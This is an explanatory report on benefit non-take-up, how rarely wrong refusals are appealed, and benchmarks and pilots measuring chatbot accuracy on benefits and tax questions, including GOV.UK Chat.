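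The figure for the year before was £22.7 billion, but the company changed its methods, so the two totals aren't comparable. For the benefits it measured the same way both times, the unclaimed sum rose from £17.3 billion to £20 billion. Most of that growth came from the expansion of Universal Credit and wider eligibility for a discount on energy bills. The unclaimed total can therefore grow because more people become entitled, even if nobody becomes less likely to claim.

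Universal Credit, the largest item, is also the hardest to check. DWP's *Income-related benefits* (2025) explains that the department can't currently produce a take-up rate for this benefit that meets its statistical standards. The nearest thing to an independent check is the 60% that Popova and colleagues found, which is a rate rather than a sum of money.

### The official rates

Governments publish take-up rates for some other benefits. They usually count recipients from their own records and use a survey only to estimate who else is entitled, which avoids relying on respondents to remember what they received. DWP's *Quick guide to tables and results for financial year ending 2024* (2025) explains this method for Pension Credit, and Credit Connect's *Up to £2.5bn Pension Credit goes unclaimed by 950,000 eligible families* (2025) reports the result. *Trends in Supplemental Nutrition Assistance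 Program Participation Rates* (Vigil and Rahimi, 2024) does the same for SNAP. The IRS's *EITC participation rates by state* covers the Earned Income Tax Credit, which the US tax agency pays to low-income workers.

| Benefit | Period | Share of entitled people who receive it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension Credit | 2023/24 | 62% | Credit Connect |
| SNAP | Fiscal year 2022 | 88% | Vigil and Rahimi |
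| SNAP, people aged 60 or over | Fiscal year 2022 | 55% | Vigil and Rahimi |
| EITC | Tax year 2022 | 78% | IRS |

Pension Credit take-up fell to 62% from 65% a year earlier, despite a government campaign running since 2022. Workplace Journal's *Nearly a million families miss out on £2.6bn in unclaimed pension credit* puts the average loss at £2,600 a year for each family that didn't claim. The department has since released newer estimates, for 2024/25, and a minister referred an MP to them in UK Parliament's *Pensioners* (2026).

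The SNAP participation rate is the highest in nearly 50 years of estimates, but it leaves out the mother in Ohio. Vigil and Rahimi counted only people who qualify under the federal limits on income and savings, and her $10,000 in the bank puts her over the savings limit. She is therefore not among the 38 million eligible people, nearly 5 million of whom went without SNAP. The rate doesn't measure how often people in her position miss out. Participation among eligible people does fall steeply as income rises, from 59% of those just above the poverty line to 32% of those more than 30% above it.

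The number of people on SNAP fell by 4.3 million, or about 10%, between February 2025 and February 2026, according to NCCP (2026), a US research centre on child poverty. In Arizona the number almost halved. Some of the people who left SNAP no longer qualify, but others may have dropped out while still eligible, and a count of recipients doesn't show how many are in each group.

The Tax Policy Center reports that almost 80% of eligible households claimed the EITC for 2016, and that they received about 85% of the money eligible households were due, because people who are due more are more likely to claim. According to the IRS, a worker without children could get at most $560 for 2022, while a family could get up to $6,935. Someone who misses the smaller credit may reasonably have decided that it wasn't worth the trouble, but it's much harder to believe that a family would decide that about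 several thousand dollars.

### Do people lack information, or is something else stopping them?

A chatbot that wrongly tells people they don't qualify for a benefit can only do harm if information affects whether people claim. If everyone who misses out already knows they qualify and is put off by the forms, the chatbot's answer makes little difference.

Interviews suggest that many people don't know they can claim. For DWP's *Pension Credit Journeys* (2026), researchers interviewed 70 people by telephone, including pensioners who received the benefit, relatives who had helped someone apply, and pensioners who seemed to be entitled but received nothing. Many had not known that they were eligible, or had assumed that their savings, their home or a partner's income ruled them out. The chatbot made the same kind of mistake about the mother in Ohio, but these people had made it without using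 a chatbot. The sample was too small and too carefully selected to show how common such beliefs are.

In the interviews, recipients over 75 often said they had heard about Pension Credit by chance. The BBC's *Seven million households missing out on benefits and support* describes a woman in London who heard about attendance allowance, a benefit for people who need care, on a radio programme. She persuaded her mother to apply on behalf of her father, who was in poor health, and the family received £110 a week.

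Studies from other countries differ on what matters most. Popova and colleagues cite Belgian research in which lack of information predicted non-take-up better than the application process or stigma did. They also cite an Austrian reform that cut non-take-up of social assistance by over 40% by simplifying applications and setting national standards, which suggests that the difficulty of applying also matters a great deal. But people who find the forms hard may differ in other ways from people who don't, so experiments that assign help by lottery give better evidence.

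Bhargava and Manoli (2015), in *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, ran an experiment with the US tax agency. They chose 35,050 people in California who had filed a tax return, seemed to qualify for the EITC, and had not claimed it even after a reminder. Together, these people had left $26 million unclaimed. The researchers sent them a second letter and varied its design at random. About 14% of those who got a letter much like the first claimed the credit. A simpler layout raised this to about 23%, and stating how much money was at stake raised it to about 31%. Letters designed to reduce stigma, or to reassure people about the time the form would take or the risk of an audit, made no clear difference.

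These people had already filed a return, so claiming took little more effort. The experiment shows that confusion and inattention can stop people from claiming even when claiming is easy. It is weaker evidence about stigma, because a sentence in a letter may not change how someone feels about accepting help. Even with the best letter, about seven in ten people didn't claim.

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, tested whether information and practical help increase enrollment in SNAP. They studied about 30,000 people aged 60 or over in Pennsylvania who were probably eligible but not enrolled. They randomly assigned people to receive nothing, letters saying they probably qualified, or the same letters with an offer of help with the application. After nine months, 6% of those who received nothing had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who received only the letters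 and 18% of those who were also offered help.

Correct information nearly doubled enrolment, adding about five people in every hundred, and the offer of help added another seven. As in the British data, the people who responded were somewhat better off than those who enrolled without any prompting.

A chatbot that wrongly tells people they can't claim a benefit does more damage than a missing letter. Many people throw away letters they didn't ask for, but someone who asks a chatbot already wants to know the answer. The wrong answer also makes practical help useless, because people don't ask for help with the form for a benefit they think they can't get.

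### Deadlines and renewals

People also lose benefits they already have. Most programmes require recipients to prove from time to time that they qualify, and those who miss the deadline can lose their benefit even if they still qualify.

The largest recent example is Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. States had to keep people enrolled during the pandemic and resumed eligibility checks in 2023. The health research organisation KFF counted more than 25 million people who lost their coverage (*Medicaid Enrollment and Unwinding Tracker*, 2024). In 69% of cases the reason was procedural, such as an unreturned form, so the state had not established whether the person still qualified, and some certainly didn't. In 2022 the US health department had forecast that 15 million people would leave the programme, of whom 6.8 million would still be eligible.

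SNAP recipients face similar checks, often with an interview. In *Program Recertification Costs*, Homonoff and Somerville (2021) studied San Francisco, which assigned interview dates more or less at random. People with a date late in the month had less time to rebook a missed interview, and more of them lost their benefit. The dates were assigned without regard to eligibility, so differences in eligibility can't explain this result.

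People can also lose benefits because they don't know about a new rule. In 2018, Arkansas began to require some adults on Medicaid to work or do similar activities for 80 hours a month and to report their hours. About 18,000 people lost their coverage before a court stopped the policy. Sommers and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and three other states. More than 95% of the people targeted by the rule seemed to meet it already or to qualify for an exemption. But a third of them hadn't heard of it, and 44% weren't sure whether it applied to them. If a chatbot had told one of them that she didn't need to do anything because she already had a job, the answer would have sounded sensible, but she could have lost her insurance by following it.

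People notice when an existing benefit stops. Someone who loses health coverage, for example, will probably find out at a pharmacy or a doctor's office, even if she never learns that she still qualified or doesn't connect the loss with the advice she got. An unclaimed tax refund is easier to miss because the money never appeared in the person's bank account. Americans generally have three years to file a return and collect a refund, after which the government keeps the money. A few weeks before the deadline for 2021 returns, the tax agency estimated that 1.1 million people had yet to collect about $1 billion, with a median refund of $781. Some will have filed in time, but many of the rest probably still don't know that they were owed money.

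### From unclaimed benefits to chatbot errors

These figures show that people often miss money they are entitled to without noticing, but not how many people a chatbot has misled. Most of the gaps are older than the technology. The SNAP rate, for example, covers a year that ended two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then, chatbots may have talked some people out of claiming and told others about benefits they had never heard of, and a take-up rate would reflect only the net effect.

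Estimating the harm requires knowing how often chatbots wrongly tell entitled people that they don't qualify, and how many of those people would otherwise have claimed. Suppose that 1,000 entitled people ask, and the chatbot wrongly tells 100 of them that they don't qualify. If they behave like the older people in Pennsylvania, only about 11 of the 100 would have enrolled after getting correct information, so at most about 11 lose their benefit because of the wrong answers. If people who ask a chatbot are much more eager to claim, and 60 of the 100 would have enrolled, up to 60 lose it.

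The earlier calculations assumed that everyone follows the chatbot's advice, so they overstate the total harm if most people told to apply never do. But how sure the chatbot should be before it says no may not change. If only 11% of people act on "apply", whether or not they are entitled, wasted and successful claims both fall to 11% of their former number, so the threshold for saying "apply" stays at 1.6%.

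## How often do people challenge a wrong refusal?

A developer might learn of wrong refusals when the people affected complain. Formal refusals are an easy test of how often people do, because a health insurer or benefits office that turns someone down normally sends a notice that says so and explains how to appeal. The mother in Ohio got nothing like that. If people with a written refusal rarely challenge it, a developer can't expect to hear much from people who don't know they have lost anything.

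### How many people appeal

Americans without health insurance from an employer or a public programme can buy it on the Marketplace created by the Affordable Care Act (ACA). KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers the plans sold on the federal website, HealthCare.gov. Their insurers denied 19% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, or about 85 million claims. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, about 3 in every 1,000, and the insurers upheld their decision in 66% of the appeals. Some patients can then go to an outside reviewer, but they did so after only about 4% of lost appeals.

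People are less passive than the figure of 3 in 1,000 suggests. These claims were for treatment that patients had already received, and a quarter of the insurers' reasons for denying them were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information. An insurer may also pay a new claim for the same treatment while the old one still counts as denied. So many of the denials probably cost the patient nothing. A 2023 KFF survey, which counted people instead of claims, found that one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal.

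Refusals before treatment are a fairer test, because the patient may have to go without. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. Its insurers require *prior authorization* for many expensive treatments, meaning they must approve them in advance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers refused 4.1 million of these requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals. Nearly nine in ten refusals went unchallenged, even though whoever ordered the treatment could have helped the patient appeal.

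The newest figures, for 2025, come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately run Medicaid plans and 43% on the Marketplace. The 67% doesn't show that reversals have become rarer since 2024, because it leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests. Insurers don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so one that reports reversing 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

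Benefit claimants in Britain have a similar right to object. Someone who disagrees with a decision about Personal Independence Payment, which helps with the extra costs of a disability, first asks the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider it and can then appeal to an independent tribunal. According to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026*, 34% of reconsiderations of a first decision led to an appeal. DWP changed its decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing in 19% of those appeals. Tribunals overturned 3% of all first decisions.

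That 3% is not the share of decisions that were wrong, because it leaves out mistakes that DWP corrected before a hearing and mistakes that claimants accepted. In reviews of existing awards, for example, tribunals overturned only 1% of decisions, but DWP conceded 45% of the appeals before the hearing.

Some people don't appeal because they don't know they can. In KFF's 2023 survey, 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert, 51% weren't sure, and 9% thought they had no such right.

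People who do discover a chatbot's mistake might report it more readily than patients appeal a denial, because a thumbs down takes one click and an appeal can take weeks. But a chatbot's wrong refusal doesn't come with a notice, a deadline or a doctor who disagrees.

### Why reversals don't give the error rate

If insurers reverse 81% of the refusals that people appeal, the share of all refusals that were wrong could still be higher or lower, because the appealed refusals are almost certainly not a random sample. A doctor's office may appeal only when it has strong evidence, in which case the refusals it doesn't appeal are more often correct. But patients may also drop a strong case because they are too ill to fight or don't know their rights, and then the unappealed refusals include many mistakes.

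In Medicare Advantage in 2024, patients or their doctors appealed 115 of every 1,000 refusals, and insurers reversed about 93. Nobody appealed the other 885, so we don't know how many of them were wrong. The table shows what different guesses about that number imply.

| Share of the 885 unchallenged refusals that were wrong | Wrong refusals per 1,000 | Share of the wrong refusals that appeals revealed |
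|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 100% |
| 10% | 181 | 51% |
| 50% | 535 | 17% |
| 81%, as among the appeals | 807 | 12% |
| All | 978 | 9% |

The true error rate could therefore be anywhere from 9% to 98%. Neither extreme is believable, but the appeal figures alone can't rule out much in between. A developer training on such records would have to choose, as with silent users, between counting unchallenged refusals as correct, which gives an error rate of 9%, and ignoring them, which gives 81%.

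Even this range holds only if insurers decide every appeal correctly. It also counts every reversed refusal as wrong, but KFF cautions that a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked a document. The patient may then have qualified all along, even though the insurer judged the papers it had correctly.

Comparing groups with different appeal rates gives mixed evidence on whether people appeal their strongest cases first. If they do, reversals should be more common where appeals are rarer. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, seems to fit this. In 2022, patients or their providers appealed 19.6% of refusals for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals, while for certain medical equipment they appealed only 1.5% of refusals and won 63.9%. But among the large Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate, 1.6%, and the lowest reversal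 rate, 51%.

Appeal procedures can also affect the reversal rate. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in Medicaid plans or on the Marketplace. KFF notes that the US health department's inspector general has suggested this makes Medicare Advantage insurers review the first appeal more carefully. A high reversal rate may therefore be due as much to careful review of appeals as to careless initial refusals. Finding out how many unchallenged refusals were wrong requires checking a random sample of them.

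### The widows who could have waited

In two other cases, officials' mistakes cost people money for years, and most of those affected had no reason to appeal because nobody had refused them anything.

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays public pensions in the United States. A widow may qualify for both a widow's benefit and a retirement benefit based on her own work, but SSA pays her no more in total than the larger of the two. If the widow's benefit is larger, she usually does better to claim only that at first, because her own retirement benefit then grows until she is 70, when she can switch to it. An ordinary application covers both benefits, so she has to ask SSA to leave her own out. SSA's staff are supposed to explain this.

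SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Higher Benefits for Dually Entitled Widow(er)s Had They Delayed Applying for Retirement* (2018) gives the example of a woman who applied in January 2011. She was due $1,403 a month as a widow or $1,140 on her own record, and SSA put her on both, for a total of $1,403. She would have received the same amount if she had claimed only the widow's benefit, so nothing about her first payment could have alerted her. The loss began when she turned 70 in August 2015. Over the next 26 months she received $39,708 instead of the $52,708 she could have had, a difference of $500 a month.

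SSA also had a system that could have warned her. Every year, SSA looks for widows and widowers who could get more by claiming their own retirement benefit, and writes to them up to three times. But because of the mistake that cost her money, this woman had already claimed hers, so the search excluded her and she wasn't sent the letters.

An audit, rather than a wave of complaints, exposed the problem. Auditors identified 13,564 people who had started both benefits in the same month before turning 70, and examined a random sample of 50. They found that 41 would have been better off waiting, with no record that staff had told any of them they could. From this they estimated that 11,123 people were affected. About 9,200 of them were already 70 or older and had together missed about $132 million, with a margin of error from $92 million to $171 million. The woman in the example had applied seven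 years earlier.

SSA agreed to act on the findings, but its lawyers then decided not to reopen the cases. SSA's "administrative finality" rules let it revise a settled decision only for certain reasons and within certain periods. Potentially all of the estimated 11,123 people therefore went without repayment. SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Widow(er) Beneficiaries Potentially Eligible for Higher Monthly Benefit Amounts* (2026) reports that SSA sent its staff a reminder in June 2018 but had added no new alerts or other controls by January 2026.

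The auditors sampled another 50 cases for the new audit. In 37, the person would have gained by waiting and the files contained no note that staff had explained the choice. Fifteen of the 37 had stated that they didn't want to claim their own retirement benefit, and SSA started it anyway. The auditors now estimate that 5,367 people could have received $113.8 million more, though some may also have been in the earlier group.

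The auditors warn that a missing note doesn't prove that nobody explained the option. SSA's lawyers made the same point when they refused to reopen the cases. Some people may have understood the option and claimed both benefits anyway, although it is hard to see why many would, since claiming both brought them no extra money at first. Even after discovering that the advice was wrong, a widow could hardly prove it without a record of the conversation. Chatbot users are better off in this one respect if someone keeps the transcript.

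### Thirty-five years of British pension errors

The British mistake involved more people and lasted longer. Under the rules for people who reached pension age before April 2016, a married woman who had paid few National Insurance contributions could get a higher state pension based on her husband's contributions. Widows and widowers could inherit part of a partner's pension, and some pensioners were due an increase at 80. These changes often fell years after the first claim, so a DWP caseworker had to set a reminder by hand in the computer system, and another had to act on it when the date came.

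Staff sometimes forgot to set the reminders, or put off acting on them while they dealt with new claims. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the underpayment of State Pension* (2021) traces the earliest known error to 1985. Pensioners and outsiders brought the problem to light, especially the former pensions minister Steve Webb and the journalist Tanya Jefferies, who began sending DWP examples in January 2020. DWP confirmed in August 2020 that it had a serious problem.

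Irene Wise was one of the people Webb helped. She retired in 2007 on a reduced pension, which should have gone up when her husband claimed his in 2013. The Independent reported that it didn't, and that she contacted Webb only after publicity about other women's cases. Like the American widow, she had kept receiving regular payments that gave no sign of a mistake.

DWP's own checks had missed the problem. From 2009, its staff checked only whether colleagues had correctly handled recent changes, such as a new address, not whether the whole pension was right. DWP also measured errors from samples of payments, but the sums lost in any one year were too small a part of total pension spending to stand out. The head of Code for America, a group that works on public services, said in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* that a sharp drop in eligibility could signal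 a fault in an AI system. Checking for sudden changes is useful, but it would probably not have caught DWP's mistakes, which built up over decades.

In January 2021 DWP began searching its own records. By September 2024 it had reviewed 857,050 cases, according to a letter from the minister, Sherlock, and found an underpayment in about one in seven. DWP's *State Pension underpayments* (2025) gives the final count as 130,948 underpayments worth £804.7 million. Widows and widowers had lost the most, £11,725 on average.

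Before that search, DWP had checked only the pensions of people who contacted it, and had paid arrears to around 2,000 of them. That is equal to about 1.5% of the final count, close to the 2% discovery rate in the earlier worked example. The match is partly luck, because the rate would have been lower if newspapers hadn't been telling women to check their pensions, and higher if DWP had waited longer for people to come forward. Still, it shows that a rate of a few per cent is realistic for mistakes that leave a person's income looking normal.

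The search came too late for some pensioners. In 2021 DWP estimated that 134,000 people had lost money and that about 40,000 of them had already died. It expected that it could not trace or pay more than 15,000 of the pensioners or their heirs. DWP normally deletes a pensioner's record within four years of their death. It paused the deletions when the search began, but Bell (2025), in *State Retirement Pensions*, told Parliament that DWP no longer had records for about 2,500 dead pensioners whose relatives had asked for a check. DWP's final count includes an unstated number of dead pensioners for whom it has found no estate to pay.

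Another group missed out, but DWP did not count them as victims of an error. Before 2008, a woman whose husband reached pension age after her had to make a new claim to get the higher pension. DWP believed that some women who never claimed were entitled to more, but decided not to review their cases because it had paid them correctly for what they had claimed. The National Audit Office notes that if one of them claims now, DWP will backdate the increase by only 12 months. Someone who believes a chatbot that wrongly tells her she doesn't qualify is in much the same position, because the agency owes her little or nothing for a claim she never made.

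### Who stays silent

A developer who learns from complaints also needs to know whether the people who complain are typical. US insurers report only total numbers of denials and appeals to the federal government, so those figures can't show whether poorer or sicker patients appeal less often. In KFF's 2023 survey, 34% of people with Marketplace plans knew of their right to an outside review, compared with 45% on Medicaid and 58% on Medicare. Medicaid is for people on low incomes, so knowledge of this right doesn't simply rise with income.

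A second British pension error shows more about people who don't respond. From 1978 to 2010, Home Responsibilities Protection (HRP) was supposed to protect the pensions of parents who stayed at home with children. Many parents' years at home were missing from their pension records because Child Benefit claims before 2000 didn't always include a National Insurance number. The UK Parliament committee that oversees public spending cited an estimate that 210,000 pensioners were affected and £1.3 billion was lost.

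This time officials couldn't search for the victims because the old Child Benefit records no longer existed. The tax authority wrote to people who might have lost out and invited them to check and apply. DWP's *Home Responsibilities Protection (HRP) State Pension underpayments* (2025) reports 370,018 letters and 12,379 underpayments found by March 2025, about 6% of the estimated 210,000. DWP had expected to reach 90% of those eligible. Jones (2025) reported in *Government 'as good as gives up' on mothers missing millions* that it has since cut that forecast to 8%.

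DWP's *Exploring take-up of missing Home Responsibilities Protection* (2025) interviewed 40 women who had been sent the letter but hadn't applied. Most used the internet little or not at all, and many relied on their children for anything online. Many hadn't finished reading the letter because they thought it was a scam or didn't concern them. Some had probably concluded wrongly that they weren't eligible. The study didn't interview women who had applied, so it can't show how much more common these traits are among women who didn't apply.

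Results from a smaller group in the same study suggest that a personal approach works better. DWP had checked a sample of pensions and found 58 people whose records definitely lacked the protection. All but ten completed an application. DWP had phoned at least some of the 58 to tell them they were eligible, whereas the people who got letters had to work that out themselves.

If people like the women in the interviews also complain less about chatbots, training on complaints will serve them worse. Suppose a chatbot wrongly refuses 100 requests from users who complain about 10% of these errors, and another 100 from a second group who complain about 1%. The developer receives 11 complaints, 10 of them from the first group. A new version makes 20 errors with the first group and 280 with the second. Complaints fall to about 5, while the number of errors rises from 200 to 300.

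Even if the developer knew both groups' complaint rates and counted each complaint from the quieter group ten times, a correction based on one or two complaints would still vary widely from month to month.

Many complaints are also mistaken. The National Audit Office found that most people who contacted DWP after the publicity about British pensions had not been affected by the errors. Some of those who had lost money may have been told that their pension was correct. A model that treated every query as a sign of a wrong pension would have been mistaken about most callers, and if it also treated every reassured caller as correctly paid, it could have missed real errors.

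## How accurate are chatbots on benefits questions, and can their users tell?

Few people challenge a wrong refusal, so complaints can't show how often chatbots are wrong. Researchers have measured accuracy more directly by asking chatbots questions that experts know the answers to. The most detailed test for SNAP is *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. It has 459 scenarios from all 50 states, Guam and the Virgin Islands. SNAP policy experts approved a list of about seven points that a reliable answer should cover for each scenario. On 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 76.93% on the 230 scenarios that Vals AI uses for published results, the highest of 50 models.

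The score is the share of the experts' points that a model's answers cover, so it doesn't mean that 23% of users would be misled. Vals AI described an earlier top score of 71.7% as the share of questions answered correctly, which the scoring doesn't support. In a sample conversation, someone who has lost SNAP in Missouri asks how long she has to spend the money left on her card. Missouri removes each deposit after 274 days, even if she keeps using the card. The model couldn't determine whether Missouri counts from the deposit or the last purchase, so it told her that and advised her to assume the stricter rule. The answer covered only three of the five points, but following its advice would keep her from losing the money. Another answer could cover six of seven points but be wrong about whether the user qualifies at all.

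Vals AI wants future versions to separate high-stakes questions from trivial ones. The current scores can't show how often a model wrongly tells people entitled to a benefit that they don't qualify.

AI models also served as the client and the grader in the test. GPT-5.5, the client, called the first reply about Missouri "super helpful" before asking five more questions. Claude Opus 4.7, the grader, agreed with the experts on 80.6% of the 124 points they both judged. It failed 15 points that the experts passed and passed 7 that they failed, so the published scores may be a few percentage points too low.

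However, the top models worked much longer than most people would wait. Claude Opus 5 took about 30 minutes and cost $3.95 per scenario. MiMo V2.6 Pro scored 69% and cost only 8 cents per scenario, but took 37 minutes. Gemini 3.8 Flash took just over three minutes and scored 65%. Free chatbots usually reply within seconds, after far less searching.

### Asking before answering

In June, Vals AI compared 12 models under four conditions, which varied whether the models could search the web and whether they could ask the client follow-up questions before answering.

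| | No web search | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| One reply only | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Follow-up questions allowed | 52.7% | 58.4% |

Follow-up questions alone raised the average score by 24.5 percentage points, and web search alone raised it by 4.5. Follow-up questions helped more because each scenario opens with a short question, and the simulated client brings out the background facts over the course of the conversation. One client asks whether a one-time work bonus affects SNAP in Indiana, and the answer depends on how large the bonus is and how often her employer pays one. A chatbot can find Indiana's rule by searching the web, but not the size of her bonus. Nor could it learn from a search that the mother with $10,000 lives in Ohio.

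The size of the gap depends on how Vals AI built the test. In the first version, since archived, follow-up questions added 7.6 points and web search added 6.9. The models did much worse in the newer version when they had to answer without asking questions first. Between the two versions, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 53% to 37% with neither aid, but rose from 62% to 68% with both. Asking questions helped in both versions, but the smaller gain in the first is a reason not to put much weight on the exact figure of 24.5 points.

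Asking a clarifying question is one of the most useful things a chatbot can do with a benefits question, even if it helps only modestly. But users tend not to give clarifying questions a thumbs up, so training on their feedback discourages asking.

### Better answers to one question

Chatbots have become much better at answering the Ohio mother's question. In August and September 2025, Propel put it to 44 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Early models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku suggested that she probably didn't qualify, though they often also told her to call her local office. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned that some states had dropped the savings limit, but they were vague and sometimes gave outdated amounts. GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4 explained that the answer depended on the state and named the 13 states that still had a limit. Some also pointed out that $10,000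 is under Nebraska's limit.

This is good evidence of progress on a single question, but a correct answer can go out of date. The agriculture department's June 2026 chart lists only 12 states with a limit. A model that learned the 2025 list and didn't check it would now warn people in one state about a limit that no longer exists. If the department goes ahead with its plan to end the states' option, a model relying on that list would wrongly tell many people that they qualify. Propel recommends repeating the same test questions whenever new models come out.

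Other questions about savings are still difficult for chatbots. Nine of the scenarios in Public Benefits Bench concern savings and other resources, and the models in the June comparison covered 66% of the experts' points on them, even with web search and follow-up questions. They averaged 56% on the 70 scenarios about people whose circumstances change while they receive SNAP, many of whom need to know whether to report the change.

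### Chatbots that hardly ever decline to answer

A chatbot that admits it doesn't know at least gives the user a reason to ask someone else. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots admit this. They used an AI model to write 22,066 questions and answers from pages on GOV.UK, the British government's website, covering benefits, tax, immigration and other topics. They put a large sample of the questions to 11 models.

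The models declined to answer between 0% and 1.37% of the time. Majithia and colleagues counted a reply as declining if the model refused, admitted that it didn't know, or gave only general information when the user had asked for specifics. An answer with a disclaimer still counted as an answer. The program that detected these replies wrongly flagged about one ordinary answer in 150, so the true rate could be close to zero for most of the models.

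The answers were usually good, but some were very bad. Majithia and colleagues split each answer into separate claims and compared them with the reference answer. Each answer's score, from 0 to 1, was high if the reference supported most of the claims and the claims covered most of the reference. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but an average of only 0.81. This could happen if about one answer in six scored zero and the rest scored 0.96, a pattern that would also produce a spread of scores close to the one reported.

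This makes errors hard for users to notice. Someone who has had five good answers has little reason to doubt the sixth, and the chatbot almost never expresses uncertainty. Majithia and colleagues warn that the consequences of wrong answers are "likely invisible" to the people who trust those answers.

The scores are less reliable than the rates at which models declined to answer. An AI model wrote the reference answers, and a small model checked claims against them. It marked true claims as unsupported if they were missing from the reference answer, which penalised long answers. The models also had to answer immediately, so the test couldn't reward one that would have asked a sensible question first.

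The Open Data Institute, the London research organisation where Majithia works, concludes that "no advice is better than bad advice" on these questions. That is right for the mother in Ohio if the chatbot would otherwise wrongly tell her no, because without an answer she might still call the benefits office. But a chatbot that declined to answer more often would also withhold many correct answers, and in the Pennsylvania experiment correct information nearly doubled SNAP enrolment.

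### What satisfied users can tell a developer

The tests so far used invented users, but the British government has tested a chatbot on real ones. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two pilots of an assistant that answers only from guidance on GOV.UK. More than 10,000 people asked it about 26,000 questions. Subject experts and automated tools measured its accuracy at 90%, up from 76% in the earliest tests. In a follow-up survey, 73% of users found it useful and 64% were satisfied.

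Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for content that the government publishes, and many of the answers they rejected got part of the question right. The chatbot left 12% of the questions within its scope unanswered. If the 90% refers only to the questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer.

The figures on user opinion are based on far less data than the accuracy figure. In the second pilot, 45 of the 641 people with access to the app answered the survey. The published percentages match 33 and 29 people out of 45, so they probably come from this survey. With so few responses, the margin of error is about plus or minus 13 or 14 percentage points, and people who answer a survey may like the chatbot more or less than those who don't.

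A larger survey wouldn't show whether users had noticed the wrong answers, because the totals don't link users' opinions to the accuracy of the answers they got. Suppose 100 people each get one answer, 90 of the answers are accurate, and 73 people find theirs useful. Both columns of this table fit those totals.

| | If users notice every error | If users notice none |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer, user finds it useful | 73 | 63 |
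| Accurate answer, user doesn't | 17 | 27 |
| Inaccurate answer, user finds it useful | 0 | 10 |
| Inaccurate answer, user doesn't | 10 | 0 |

In the first column, the chatbot's developers could learn a lot from users' opinions, but in the second, training on them would reward every inaccurate answer and penalise only accurate ones. To find out which column is closer to the truth, the Government Digital Service would have to match users' opinions with expert reviews of the answers they received. People in the app pilot asked about four questions each, so the 45 who responded probably asked around 190 questions and received fewer than 20 inaccurate answers, which would be enough for a rough first look.

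Government Digital Service reports that the chatbot takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer, and that satisfaction rose when researchers simulated faster replies, with no change in accuracy. The developers had found that the latest models were more powerful but slower, and chose accuracy over speed. If they had chosen the model by satisfaction alone, they might have ended up with a faster but less accurate one. They also don't seem to be training on users' reactions, since the government says it doesn't use the conversations to train the underlying language models, according to the consumer organisation Which?.

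An older British trial, the Behavioural Insights Team's *AI chatbots in public services* (2023), compared people's accuracy with their opinions. About 5,000 people answered questions on renting and health using a government web page, and most of them could also ask a chatbot on the page. The groups with a chatbot got fewer answers right overall, but they found the task easier, and 90–91% called the information helpful, compared with 92% of the group without one. People who used the chatbot did better than those who ignored it, though they may just have been more careful. The technology is out of date, but the trial shows that people can do worse at a task and still rate the information almost as highly.

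### Tax answers that go wrong later

Anyone with the government's app can now use GOV.UK Chat. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group tested it on common tax questions in May 2026, and some answers were good (*The new GOV.UK chatbot*, 2026). When asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needs to file a tax return, the chatbot gave the correct £10,000 threshold and added that other circumstances might still require one.

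But when the testers asked whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister, the chatbot answered that no tax would be due. In fact, UK tax law generally treats a gift like this as if the owner had sold the house at its market value. If the owner bought it for £150,000 and it is now worth £250,000, the owner has made a taxable gain of £100,000 unless an exemption applies, even though the sister paid nothing.

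This wrong no tells her that she doesn't need to do anything. It is good news, and it sounds plausible because most people wouldn't expect to pay tax on a house they gave away, so she would probably rate it highly. Unlike the mother in Ohio, she may well discover the mistake, but only when the tax authority, HMRC, writes to her. That could be many months after she rated the answer. Which? reports that users can see past conversations for 90 days and that the government keeps logs for 12 months, so if HMRC takes longer than a year, nobody may be able to connect the tax bill with the answer. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group advises people to take screenshots.

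She would also have to pay for the mistake herself. Which? explains that someone who follows a wrong answer from the chatbot still owes the tax and may have to pay a penalty. HMRC sometimes has to honour its own incorrect advice, but only when the taxpayer had good reason to trust it and collecting the tax would be unfair enough to amount to an abuse of power. Which? thinks this defence is unlikely to succeed because the app repeatedly displays warnings to check its answers.

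A third answer was right for some people and wrong for others. The testers asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to pay back their winter fuel payment, and the chatbot began with a confident no. Pensioners have to repay it if their total taxable income is over £35,000, so the answer is wrong for someone who also has £3,000 of rent or interest. The chatbot then suggested checking the threshold, but a reader who stopped at the first line would have missed that.

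When a journalist at Which? asked about tax on rental income, the chatbot left out new digital reporting rules for landlords who earn more than £50,000. It explained the rules in detail when she asked about them directly, but someone who had never heard of them wouldn't have known to ask.

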